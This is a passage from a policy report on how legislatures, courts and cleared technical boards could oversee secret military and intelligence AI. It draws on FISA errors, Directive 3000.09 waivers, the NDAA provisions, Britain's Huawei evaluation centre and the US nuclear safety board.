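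Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both houses of Parliament. It elected Lord Beamish, a former defence minister, as its chair in December 2024. Ministers can withhold sensitive information from the committee, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner has stronger powers. He and his fellow judicial commissioners must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants after a minister has signed them. His Technology Advisory Panel advises him on how changes in technology affect surveillance and privacy, so he can consult it when an agency proposes to search intercepted messages with a new model.

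The Dutch divide oversight between two committees. The TIB has three members, most of them with experience as judges, and checks a minister's permission for hacking or interception before the intelligence services act on it. The permission lapses if the TIB finds it unlawful. The CTIVD examines how the services have used their powers. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved some checks on cyber operations from the TIB to the CTIVD, and let the CTIVD order the services to stop. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, had resigned in 2022 because he thought the plan for the law weakened advance approval. His objection matters for AI as well, because a model may have already searched the data by the time someone reviews an ongoing operation.

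Canada's NSIRA can follow an issue across departments, though it has no power to stop anything. In early 2026 it told ministers that it was reviewing how Canada's security and intelligence organisations use and govern AI.

### Faults that leaks exposed and faults that overseers found

When the FBI wants to watch someone in the United States whom it suspects of working for a foreign power, it sends a written application to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Agents must keep a file of documents supporting each factual statement in it, but the judges normally see only the application. The target doesn't know about the case and so can't correct errors in the application.

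In March 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, published a review of those files. His staff picked 29 applications about Americans from eight FBI field offices, all of which the court had approved in secret. The FBI could not find the files for four of them. In each of the other 25, the staff found statements that the file contradicted or did not support, with an average of about 20 problems per application.

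If Horowitz had drawn the 25 applications at random, they would show with 95% confidence that at least 89% of all applications had such problems, since 0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05. His staff chose them by judgement, so the calculation is only a rough guide. An unsupported statement may still be true. The Justice Department later told the court that it had found two material errors in the 29 applications and that neither undermined the legal grounds for surveillance. The department was judging its own work, but its finding suggests that most of the errors were minor.

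Horowitz deserves credit for finding the problem in these 29 cases, since nobody had leaked anything about them. But he examined them because of an earlier inquiry into the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The press had revealed that surveillance in 2017. The court had approved four applications to watch Page, and Horowitz found 17 significant errors or omissions in them.

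The Privacy Board's best-known report also followed a leak. In June 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In its January 2014 report, the Board concluded, by three votes to two, that the law did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The Board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended bulk collection in 2015.

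The Board had a good excuse for not finding the programme earlier, because its first full-time chair had started work only days before the leak. Other cleared overseers had known about it for years. The surveillance court had renewed it more than 30 times since 2006, and the intelligence committees had received briefings. Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the law. As a cleared overseer, he could see the fault, but he could not lawfully explain the interpretation to the people who could have acted on it.

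The same programme also provides evidence in the court's favour. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been comparing new phone records with an alert list every day. The court's rules required a reasonable suspicion about each number, but only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met that standard. In March, four years before the leak, Judge Reggie Walton barred the NSA from searching the records without the court's approval in each case, except in an emergency, and the restriction lasted for months. But he learned of the violations from the government, nearly three years after the court first approved the programme.

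The Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry into CIA detention was far more thorough than either of these, and far slower. The CIA began holding and harshly interrogating terrorism suspects in 2002, and at first told only a few congressional leaders. The full committee received its first briefing on 6 September 2006, the day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the programme and ten months after the *Washington Post* reported on the secret prisons. Committee staff started examining CIA records after the *New York Times* revealed in December 2007 that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations.

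In March 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 for a full inquiry into the CIA's detention and interrogation programme. Its staff went through more than six million pages of documents and wrote a report of more than 6,700 pages. They concluded that the CIA had misled the White House, Congress and the public about how well the interrogations worked, and that at least 26 of 119 detainees had not met the agency's own standard for detention. The committee released a redacted summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, almost six years after President Obama had ended the programme. The full report is still classified. The CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched a computer network set aside for the committee's staff during the inquiry.

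British inspectors had a similar experience with MI5, the domestic security service. In 2019 MI5 told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner that it had been breaking the rules on storing and deleting intercepted data. A tribunal later found serious failings going back to late 2014. Until MI5 reported itself, the commissioner and his fellow judicial commissioners had approved warrants assuming that it was handling the data properly. After the disclosure, he could examine its warrant applications more strictly.

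In 2020 the Dutch CTIVD reported that the intelligence services had mishandled some bulk datasets, which it had discovered through its own investigation rather than a leak or a confession. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, filed a complaint based on the public report, and in 2022 the CTIVD ordered the services to destroy five datasets. The CTIVD's rulings on complaints were binding, although its ordinary findings were not. The report contained enough detail for the group to complain without a clearance, an example of one forum's findings helping another, as Bovens expects.

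In these cases, overseers found the most when they read the underlying records, such as the FBI's files, the CIA's cables or the Dutch datasets. Those who relied on an agency's summary tended to miss the fault. A committee overseeing a targeting model would therefore learn more from a sample of the model's recommendations and their outcomes than from a briefing on its accuracy.

The public record probably makes cleared oversight look less effective than it is, because an overseer who persuades an agency to drop a bad plan may never be able to say so. Officials may also behave better because they know someone could read their files. Both effects are hard to measure. But anyone who proposes cleared oversight as a substitute for publication has to explain why it would work sooner for AI than it did for phone records or CIA prisons.

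### The gap between intelligence and combat

Most of these bodies would have no say over an AI system that helps choose targets in a war. The surveillance court and the British commissioner mainly examine intrusions on privacy. Their rules would apply when an analyst intercepts messages and uses a model to search them, but not when a military planner uses the same model to rank buildings for an airstrike. The Privacy Board's remit is counterterrorism, so it would not cover most of a war against another state.

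American law makes a similar distinction for Congress. The president must report covert actions to the intelligence committees, but the definition of covert action excludes "traditional military activities". The armed services committees receive notice within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, including some cyber operations and lethal strikes outside declared theatres of active armed conflict, but not strikes inside those theatres. The notice requirement doesn't cover the software that recommended an operation.

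That leaves military AI mainly to the armed services committees, which can demand Pentagon records but often don't know what to ask for. Senator Warren, who sits on the Senate committee, still had to write to Hegseth for the May contracts. Patel's review of Deeks's book mentions a further worry, that Congress may not want to scrutinize military AI closely because both parties see AI as essential to competition with China.

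Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee had a similar problem over a drone strike. In August 2015 the Royal Air Force killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria. The committee examined the intelligence about him and reported in 2017 that he had posed a very serious threat. But the government treated the military operation as outside the inquiry and withheld officials' advice to ministers, so the committee could assess the evidence of a threat but not the decision to kill him. If a model had combined the intelligence and recommended a strike, the committee might have seen the model's inputs but not its recommendation.

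The Dutch newspaper *NRC* revealed in November 2020 that an army unit, the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, had been collecting information about Dutch citizens and groups from the internet during the pandemic. The unit had no adequate legal basis for this. The TIB and CTIVD supervise the military intelligence service, but the unit belonged to the army, so neither committee was responsible for it. The defence minister suspended its data collection soon after the story appeared.

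Canada has partly closed the gap between oversight of intelligence agencies and oversight of the military. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) may review any department's national security or intelligence activities, including those of the armed forces, and it has examined how the military handles human sources. It could therefore track the use of an AI model from an intelligence agency to a military headquarters, but only if that use was connected to national security or intelligence, and it could only recommend changes.

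A legislature could extend one of these bodies' powers to combat, but an AI system may propose hundreds of targets in the afternoon a judge needs to read one warrant application. Advance approval would therefore have to cover the system and the conditions for using it, and reviewers would check a sample of its recommendations later. The Pentagon already does something close to this for some autonomous weapons, with its own officials as the reviewers.

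### Directive 3000.09 and its waivers

The rules for those weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, whether testers have shown that the weapon works in realistic conditions and whether commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The directive exempts some systems from this review, such as certain human-supervised defences against sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need.

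For years Congress had no systematic way of knowing when the Pentagon used a waiver. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, one of the annual laws that set Pentagon policy, changed this with a reporting rule, which AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* identifies as section 1061. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, with its reasons, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. It may put details in a classified annex.

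This notice requirement is a good model for reporting on secret AI because Congress learns of a specific decision soon after an official makes it. Committee staff know that a waiver exists and can ask for the test results behind it. But the notice comes after the decision, and possibly after the weapon's first use. The public may never see it, since AGORA's summary mentions no requirement to publish it.

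The duty to report waivers also covers only weapons that need a review. A language model that recommends a target to an officer, who then makes the decision, is not an autonomous weapon under the directive. The Pentagon could therefore deploy it across a war zone without a review, and would have no waiver to report.

A further weakness is that the Pentagon writes the directive. If it removed the senior review from a new version, officials would have no review to waive, and the reports to Congress would stop just as the controls became weaker. The committees would at least know why, because an earlier authorisation act requires the Pentagon to tell them within 30 days when it changes the directive.

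The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego soon asked the Pentagon how it would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether officials had assessed the risk that adversaries would use accidents with autonomous weapons to turn allies against the United States (Gallego, 2026).

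The memorandum contains some commitments to oversight. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties, and orders officials to develop standard methods for testing national security AI and publish them "where appropriate". It also provides for a classified annex, so the public can't know all of the rules.

The new memorandum also rescinds the Biden administration's memorandum of October 2024, which required annual lists of high-impact AI systems. Patel hoped agencies would summarise these lists for the public. The Biden memorandum also required agencies' AI oversight staff to write annual reports and release unclassified versions as far as practicable. The new memorandum orders a replacement policy with "reporting requirements" but doesn't specify who should receive the reports. Unless the replacement restores these duties, outside overseers have lost lists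 they could have used to decide which systems to examine.

### What the 2026 act requires on assessment

The 2026 act also tries to improve the Pentagon's own assessments. Section 1533 creates a team from across the department to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, says the framework will include levels based on the risk of each use and a process for reviewing and approving uses. The team has until June 2027 to produce the framework, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems.

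A common framework would help cleared overseers. At present an Army project and a Navy project can measure accuracy in different ways, so a committee that obtained both results might not be able to compare them. But the officials who would do the assessments work for the organisation that wants the systems. A model that entered classified networks in May 2026 could also be in use for 20 months before anyone had to assess it under the framework.

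LawAI, a research institute, considers section 1535 one of the most important provisions for oversight. It establishes an AI Futures Steering Committee, run by senior Pentagon officials, which must consider the effects that much more capable AI could have on defence and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Legislators could then compare the developers' predictions of risk with forecasts from their customer, although the officials may get much of their information from the same companies.

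The act is stricter about foreign suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that section 1532 bans the Pentagon from using or buying AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among others. The defence secretary can make exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. Congress evidently can ban a class of AI systems, but it has largely let the Pentagon decide which uses of American models are acceptable.

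### The competing 2027 bills

The bills for fiscal year 2027 would go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It closely follows a bill by Reed and Coons, two of the senators who later wrote to complain about AI governance, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The House version, set out in a subcommittee's draft from May, leaves more to the Pentagon (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*).

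| Subject | Senate committee's version | House draft of May |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Turns its review process into law | Orders the Pentagon to update it |
| Human control | People must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it | The Pentagon sets requirements for human involvement |
| Testing | The operational test office checks that systems work against adversaries who adapt | The Pentagon sets rules for testing and rapid retesting |
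| Records | Systems keep the data and logic behind their choice of targets | The Pentagon sets requirements for auditing |
| Failures | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | A programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities |

The Senate version would put the review into law, so the Pentagon could not abolish it with a new directive. Its rule on records may matter even more, because after a mistaken strike, investigators with access to the classified network could compare the data and logic behind the target selection with what was there. The "logic" could be hard to supply for a neural network, but testers could still rerun the case using the input data, the output and the model version.

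The Senate version also prohibits using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits a ban on AI choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Liang considers the Senate version less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. It still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

Unlike the present directive, the House draft covers AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, even if a person makes the final choice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, who calls the extension to mission planning a "big change". The extension would bring the directive closer to how the military uses language models. However, the Pentagon would write the detailed rules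 and could again use words as vague as "appropriate".

A lack of funding may limit the Senate's plan. The plan would require the operational test office to check that autonomous systems are robust, but the administration's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. The number of systems is also likely to grow. KJZZ reports that Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September.

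Neither version has become law. The House passed its bill on 22 July, mostly along party lines (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* confirms that the bill still included the AI incident programme. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July. The Democrats who blocked it objected to the Iran war and the level of spending rather than the AI provisions.

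Committee staff began merging the two versions in September, before the Senate had passed its own. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the leaders of the armed services committees planned to meet the following week and neither chamber was likely to vote before December. It still expected a law to pass. Its list of the main disputes does not include the AI rules, which could mean that they will survive or that leaders could trade them away without much notice. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* also describes negotiations as unfinished.

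The midterm elections may lead Congress to use its existing powers more forcefully. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and, according to Legal 500, have promised intense scrutiny of Pentagon contracts from the past two years. New committee chairs could subpoena the agreements Warren asked for and the test results.

Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reports that Trump told federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information about their government work, and to cooperate with it on those requests. The order could help officials stop a company from releasing classified details by mistake. It could also discourage an AI developer from telling a committee about a fault that the Pentagon has kept quiet, because the developer's largest government customer would know about the request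 before the committee received an answer.

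## Cleared technical boards for nuclear safety and Huawei equipment

Parliamentary and judicial overseers have few people who can judge whether a secret test was any good, even when a committee can subpoena the report. Some groups of engineers and scientists have examined secret weapons, nuclear sites or a company's private source code and publicly reported what was wrong. One was a British centre that tested equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The United States has a board for the safety of its nuclear weapons sites, and in 1990 a panel of three physicists reviewed the weapons themselves.

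### How Britain tested Huawei's equipment

BT, Britain's largest network operator, told officials in 2003 that Huawei wanted part of a contract to upgrade BT's network, and signed with Huawei in 2005. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), officials did not raise the security risk of Huawei's involvement with ministers until 2006.

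In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Its engineers worked for Huawei and held the same clearance as British intelligence officers. ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Fears over BT and Chinese Kit* (2013) reported that Huawei paid all the centre's costs, and that Parliament's intelligence committee feared the company was in effect policing itself. The committee wanted the intelligence agency GCHQ to employ the staff instead.

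Kim Darroch, the national security adviser, disagreed in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei had signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, so engineers from outside the company would have found it harder to get the code. He recommended that the staff stay at Huawei, that GCHQ lead the selection of senior managers, and that a new Oversight Board check the centre's independence and competence.

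The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, has chaired that board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from government departments and telephone companies. If members disagreed, GCHQ could decide. Each year, cleared auditors from Ernst & Young, paid by the government, checked whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered with the evaluation centre.

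The centre, the NCSC and the telephone companies drew up a list of products to test, which the NCSC had to approve. The engineers read Huawei's source code in a secure building and looked for weaknesses in equipment set up like the companies' real networks. Some evaluations covered a single product, and others covered a company's whole arrangement of Huawei products. The NCSC wanted every relevant product tested at least once every two years. The engineers sent the results to Huawei, which was supposed to fix the flaws, and to the telephone companies, which had to manage the risk in the meantime.

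These tests would be of little use if Huawei had installed different code from what the engineers had read. The centre therefore tried to build the software from the source code and compare the result with the version in use, a check called binary equivalence.

### Why the board gave only limited assurance

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the arrangements had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security. A year later, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* offered only "limited assurance" that they had.

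One reason was that nobody could trace the code from the test laboratory to the network. Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only a subset of its source code. When the company sent the code again in 2017, every new package contained more than the one it replaced. The build process was also so disorderly that, after a lot of work on four trial products, the engineers had a repeatable build for only one. The other reason was that Huawei's products relied on an outside supplier's software that would lose regular support in 2020, often before the products went out of service.

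The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* was harsher, describing "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. The centre found 70 complete copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in the software for a mobile base station. A later release had only six copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. In one part of the base station that handled untrusted traffic, about 11% of direct calls to memory-copying functions used unsafe versions. Some of Huawei's code gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one, which would mislead anyone checking the code by eye.

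At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei described how it managed software components and presented evidence that its staff followed the process. The NCSC's specialists then picked OpenSSL as their own example and had specific searches run on Huawei's live development database. The results showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including unsupported ones. An AI evaluator could similarly let a developer present its safety process, then choose a model version and ask for the records for that version.

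The board's reports gave the number and type of faults, but not enough detail for an attacker to find a particular flaw easily. The NCSC said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Each year from 2018 to 2021, the board decided it did not need a confidential annex, so the public could read its full assessment.

According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei had effectively dealt with all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported in 2020. Huawei and the telephone companies had also updated or replaced about half of the circuit boards with the outdated operating system, and another 23% were no longer supported. But the centre saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering that year.

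In July 2020 the government ordered the removal of Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The reports did not directly cause this decision, though they may have made it easier to defend. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* states that the board had no input into that year's policy changes. The government acted after new American sanctions, which the NCSC thought would make some Huawei products too difficult to assess.

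### Whether Huawei's money affected the findings

Vendor funding doesn't always lead to favourable findings. Huawei paid for the centre and had executives on the Oversight Board, but the board still agreed unanimously to publish reports that were very bad for the company.

The safeguards probably explain much of this. The NCSC sponsored the engineers' clearances, led the choice of their managers and approved the list of products, so an engineer had less reason to please Huawei than an ordinary employee would. The NCSC also reviewed the centre's technical work each year.

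The government's incentives mattered too. Huawei was a Chinese company, so Britain had no national champion to protect by hiding faults in its equipment. Britain did have some reason to defend an arrangement it had relied on for years, and the NCSC called the discovery of the defects a sign of "the model working properly". The Pentagon badly wants the AI it is buying from American companies. If OpenAI or Google paid for a similar centre, both the vendor and the customer might prefer good results, and the British case can't show whether the centre would still report faults under that pressure.

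Huawei's ownership of the centre caused problems with access and timing. In 2016 the centre reported many of the faults in how Huawei managed its code. Huawei rejected the findings, but the Oversight Board later confirmed that the faults were real and affected products across the company. In 2020 a contractual matter restricted the NCSC's choice of products to test, which the board said must not happen. Huawei was late in fulfilling six of nine hardware requests that year, although the board found that this hadn't affected the centre's work. American sanctions on Huawei also reduced the centre's productivity, and in November 2020 the centre had to move into a separate company.

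The favourable 2017 verdict is harder to interpret, because it came after Huawei had rejected the centre's internal report. Huawei may have influenced the board, or members may have expected the company to fix the problems. The annual audits found no major concerns about independence, but they cannot settle the question because they did not examine the quality of the testing or whether the whole arrangement was sensible.

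Paying evaluators from the customer's budget also has risks. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government on secret subjects since 1960, depends on contracts with the agencies it advises. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, dropped the group after it refused to accept members DARPA had proposed. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its main contract with JASON. The group survived both times only because other officials found money for it. Funding AI evaluators through a levy on all suppliers, with the amount set by Congress, would give any single vendor and the Pentagon less power over the evaluators' budget.

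### The board for nuclear weapons sites

The US Energy Department operates the sites that make and maintain nuclear weapons, and it also regulates safety at those sites. Congress created an independent board in 1988 because of growing concern about how well the department protected workers and the public, according to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026). The Pentagon similarly both uses military AI systems and decides whether they are safe enough.

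The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) should have five members, appointed by the president with the Senate's approval. According to the DNFSB, they must be civilians and respected experts in nuclear safety, with no more than three from one political party. The law gives the board access to the Department of Energy's sites, staff and records, including classified ones. Some of the board's inspectors work permanently at the largest sites.

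When the board finds a serious danger, it can send the energy secretary a formal recommendation, which it publishes without classified material. The secretary must publicly accept or reject it. The department can reject the advice because, as Exchange Monitor notes, the board has no regulatory authority, but the secretary must then take public responsibility for leaving the danger in place.

This can be enough to get expensive work done. In 2009 the board warned that an earthquake followed by a fire at PF-4, the plutonium-handling building at Los Alamos, could expose people outside the site to more than a hundred times the radiation dose in the department's guideline. The department accepted the recommendation, removed combustible material and strengthened parts of the building, but the work has been slow. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, notes that the board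 issued another report on PF-4 in October 2025.

### The 2018 dispute and the empty seats

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that narrowed the board's access. The order let officials withhold drafts and internal deliberations, and it focused the board's role on facilities where an accident could harm people beyond the site boundary, which would have left out many dangers to workers. The department said the change would clarify roles and make contractors more accountable. The board objected that the order conflicted with the law, and it held public hearings.

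Congress sided with the board in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, which specified that the board's access must be prompt and unfettered and required the department to explain refusals in writing. The department revised its order, and in 2022 the two sides signed an agreement on working together. The board's legal right of access did not prevent the dispute, but it gave the board something to enforce. The order being public also helped, because members of Congress could compare it with the law. If the Pentagon restricted an AI board's access through a classified instruction, the board would need a guaranteed way to tell Congress.

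The board has since lost most of its members. It fell below its quorum of three in early 2025, when Joyce Connery left. Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, finished his second term on 18 October. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that this left Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, as the only member. DNFSB's *Press Releases* announced Lee's Senate confirmation in 2024 but had announced no new member by April 2026.

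Congressional auditors warned that after a year without a quorum the board could offer "only nonbinding advice", according to The Spokesman-Review. The board's formal recommendations were never binding either, but the secretary, who can ignore ordinary advice, had to answer them in public. The staff continue to inspect sites, and Summers gave senior officials the power to require reports from the department before leaving, according to Exchange Monitor.

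Members left and nobody replaced them, so the seats emptied without anyone having to dismiss a member. The 2020 act that protected the board's access also stopped members from staying past the end of their terms in most cases, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains. The act made an exception to preserve a quorum, but the board no longer had one by October 2025. Congress could avoid this problem on an AI board by letting members stay until the Senate confirms their successors.

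Members can also weaken a board. GAO cites earlier assessments that blamed a decline in the board's effectiveness largely on bad relationships among its members. In 2017 the chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately suggested to the White House that it abolish the board.

### What three physicists found in 1990

A separate review examined accidents with the weapons themselves. In May 1990 the *Washington Post* reported that the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories were worried about the safety of some weapons. The House Armed Services Committee then asked three physicists to investigate. Sidney Drell of Stanford led the panel. The others were Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, and John Foster, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and headed research at the Pentagon.

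All three had clearances and knew enough physics to question the designers' calculations. They found that many weapons lacked the best available protection. Only about half the stockpile had a modern electrical system to prevent accidental detonation, and about a quarter used an explosive much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash.

Three-dimensional computer simulations had also shown that some warheads were more likely to produce an accidental nuclear explosion than their designers had believed. Officials had approved these warheads on the best evidence they had at the time, but better methods made those approvals less reliable. Approval of an AI model can also become less reliable if somebody finds a new way around its safeguards after it has passed its tests.

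The panel was particularly concerned about the Trident II submarine missile. Its warheads used the more sensitive explosive and sat around the third-stage motor, whose propellant could detonate. If a crew dropped a missile while loading it, the propellant might explode and set off the explosive in the warheads, scattering plutonium. The danger came from how the warheads and missile fitted together, and the Energy Department was responsible for the warheads while the Navy was responsible for the missile.

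In December 1990 the committee published an unclassified version of the panel's findings. It named the weapons and explained the dangers in general terms that an ordinary reader could understand, but left out the design details.

The panel's influence on the government was mixed. Its report supported keeping an older missile, the SRAM-A, off bombers kept ready to take off, because a fire on the runway could have spread plutonium. But Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had already taken the missiles off those bombers in June, after the press reports and the laboratory directors' testimony. Engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, had been pressing for better safety in such weapons since 1974, so the publicity seems to have prompted within weeks a change that 16 years of internal warnings had not. Many other old weapons left the stockpile soon afterwards, although many of them would have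 been retired anyway because the Cold War was ending.

The Navy kept the Trident II's basic design because a safer explosive and propellant would have been heavier or less powerful, reducing the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry. When the Energy Department began producing refurbished versions of its newest warhead, the W88, in 2021, it again used the conventional explosive. The Navy may have been right that careful handling made the remaining risk acceptable. But the panel could not demand a reply, so the public never received the kind of official answer to each recommendation that the energy secretary has to give.

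### Conditions for an effective board

The three bodies had different strengths:

| Condition | Huawei centre and its board | Nuclear safety board | Drell panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access by right | By agreement with Huawei, backed by the government | By law | Through Congress's request |
| Technical staff | About 40 cleared engineers | Engineers and resident inspectors | Three senior physicists |
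| Protected tenure | Partial, since Huawei employed the staff | Fixed terms, but no guarantee of replacements | Not needed for a short review |
| Public findings | Annual reports | Recommendations and letters | One unclassified report |
| Duty to reply | Huawei had to present plans, but no law set the terms | The secretary must accept or reject publicly | None |

The conditions deal with different failures. Without access, a board may examine the wrong material, as the Huawei centre did when it received incomplete code. Without technical staff, it has to accept the vendor's explanation. Public findings and a duty to reply matter later, when the board has found a fault and the people responsible would prefer not to fix it. Three cases can't prove that every condition is necessary, however. The Drell panel did good work with no permanent staff, and Huawei fixed flaws without a legal duty to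 reply.

The bodies also had some leverage beyond their formal powers, because British telephone companies could buy from Huawei's competitors and Congress could refuse money for a weapon. An AI board would be weaker if the Pentagon had already decided to deploy a model regardless of the board's findings.

### Whether such a board could keep up with AI

The duty to reply would be the easiest condition to transfer. Congress could require the defence secretary to publicly accept or reject each recommendation from an AI board by a fixed date, with any secret details in a classified annex. This would work even if the models changed every month, because it depends on officials rather than the technology.

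Access would be more complicated for an AI board. The Huawei centre needed a company's code and the nuclear board needs a government's records, but an AI board would need both. A law would therefore have to cover contractors as well as the Pentagon. Otherwise, each could tell the board to request the information from the other.

The number of systems is a more serious obstacle. In 2019 the Huawei centre completed 42 product evaluations and ended the year with 39 staff. At that pace, it would need nine years to examine each of the Pentagon's 378 reported AI use cases once. Examining them all every two years would take about 175 staff. These estimates are rough. An AI board could automate many tests and skip low-risk uses such as drafting routine letters, but a targeting system might take far longer to assess than a router.

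Frequent updates make the problem worse. Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of their public release, while the Huawei centre's recruits typically needed six months just to get clearances. The board would have to keep a set of secret tests ready and run them on every new version, saving detailed investigations for large changes or surprising results. It could also require developers to report changes to a model's training or safeguards, much as a nuclear site reports changes to a building.

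Checking that the Pentagon has installed the tested model should be easier than it was with Huawei's software. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in files. An inspector can compute a digital fingerprint of the tested files and compare it with the fingerprint of the files on the classified network. The board would also need a record of any instructions, documents or tools the Pentagon had added.

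Laboratory tests of the model alone would not be enough, because the danger may come from how the parts fit together, as with the Trident II's warheads and rocket motor. The Huawei centre's tests of whole networks are a better precedent than its tests of single products. The board could also place inspectors in a few commands, as the nuclear board does at weapons sites, to check some of a model's recommendations against the outcomes. Commanders would have good reason to limit these checks during a battle, but not to refuse inspectors access to the records afterwards.

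Suitable staff for an AI board would be hard to find. Darroch's 2013 review noted a shortage of skilled people for the Huawei centre. Vetting made the shortage worse, and in 2017 three recruits failed their clearance after the centre had hired them. Many of the people who best understand the leading AI models work for the developers or own shares in them, and others are foreign citizens who could not easily get an American clearance.

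A ban on anyone with past ties to a developer would exclude too many useful people. Foster had run a weapons laboratory, and that experience probably helped the Drell panel ask the right questions, while Drell and Townes had spent most of their careers at universities. An AI board could likewise include a few former developers if they had sold their shares and could not return to the industry for some years. It could also borrow specialists from the national laboratories, where NNSA staff have already tested Claude against classified facts. On the Huawei Oversight Board, representatives of telephone companies had to leave discussions in which their employers had a commercial interest. An AI board could adopt that rule, but if most of its experts had worked for the same two or three developers, the rule might exclude everyone who understood the model.

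## Ways to publish part of a classified evaluation

If an AI board found a fault, the board, the Pentagon and the developer would each have to decide how much of it to make public. AI safety laws give them little guidance, because these laws mostly exempt military work or let developers withhold information about it.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a company runs them (Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). A developer that sells one model to hospitals and to an army must still follow the Act for the civilian product, but the Act doesn't require it to disclose how a version reserved for the army performed.

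Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security is each member state's responsibility and that public international law governs defence policy. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but it doesn't require them to publish what they find.

The AI Act's national security exclusion may be narrower than it looks. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a Verfassungsblog essay, Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. Under those rulings, EU law still applied when a government pursued national security by placing obligations on private companies. EU rules might therefore cover a secret order that made a telephone company run an AI system, but would be much less likely to cover an army testing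 a system it had bought.

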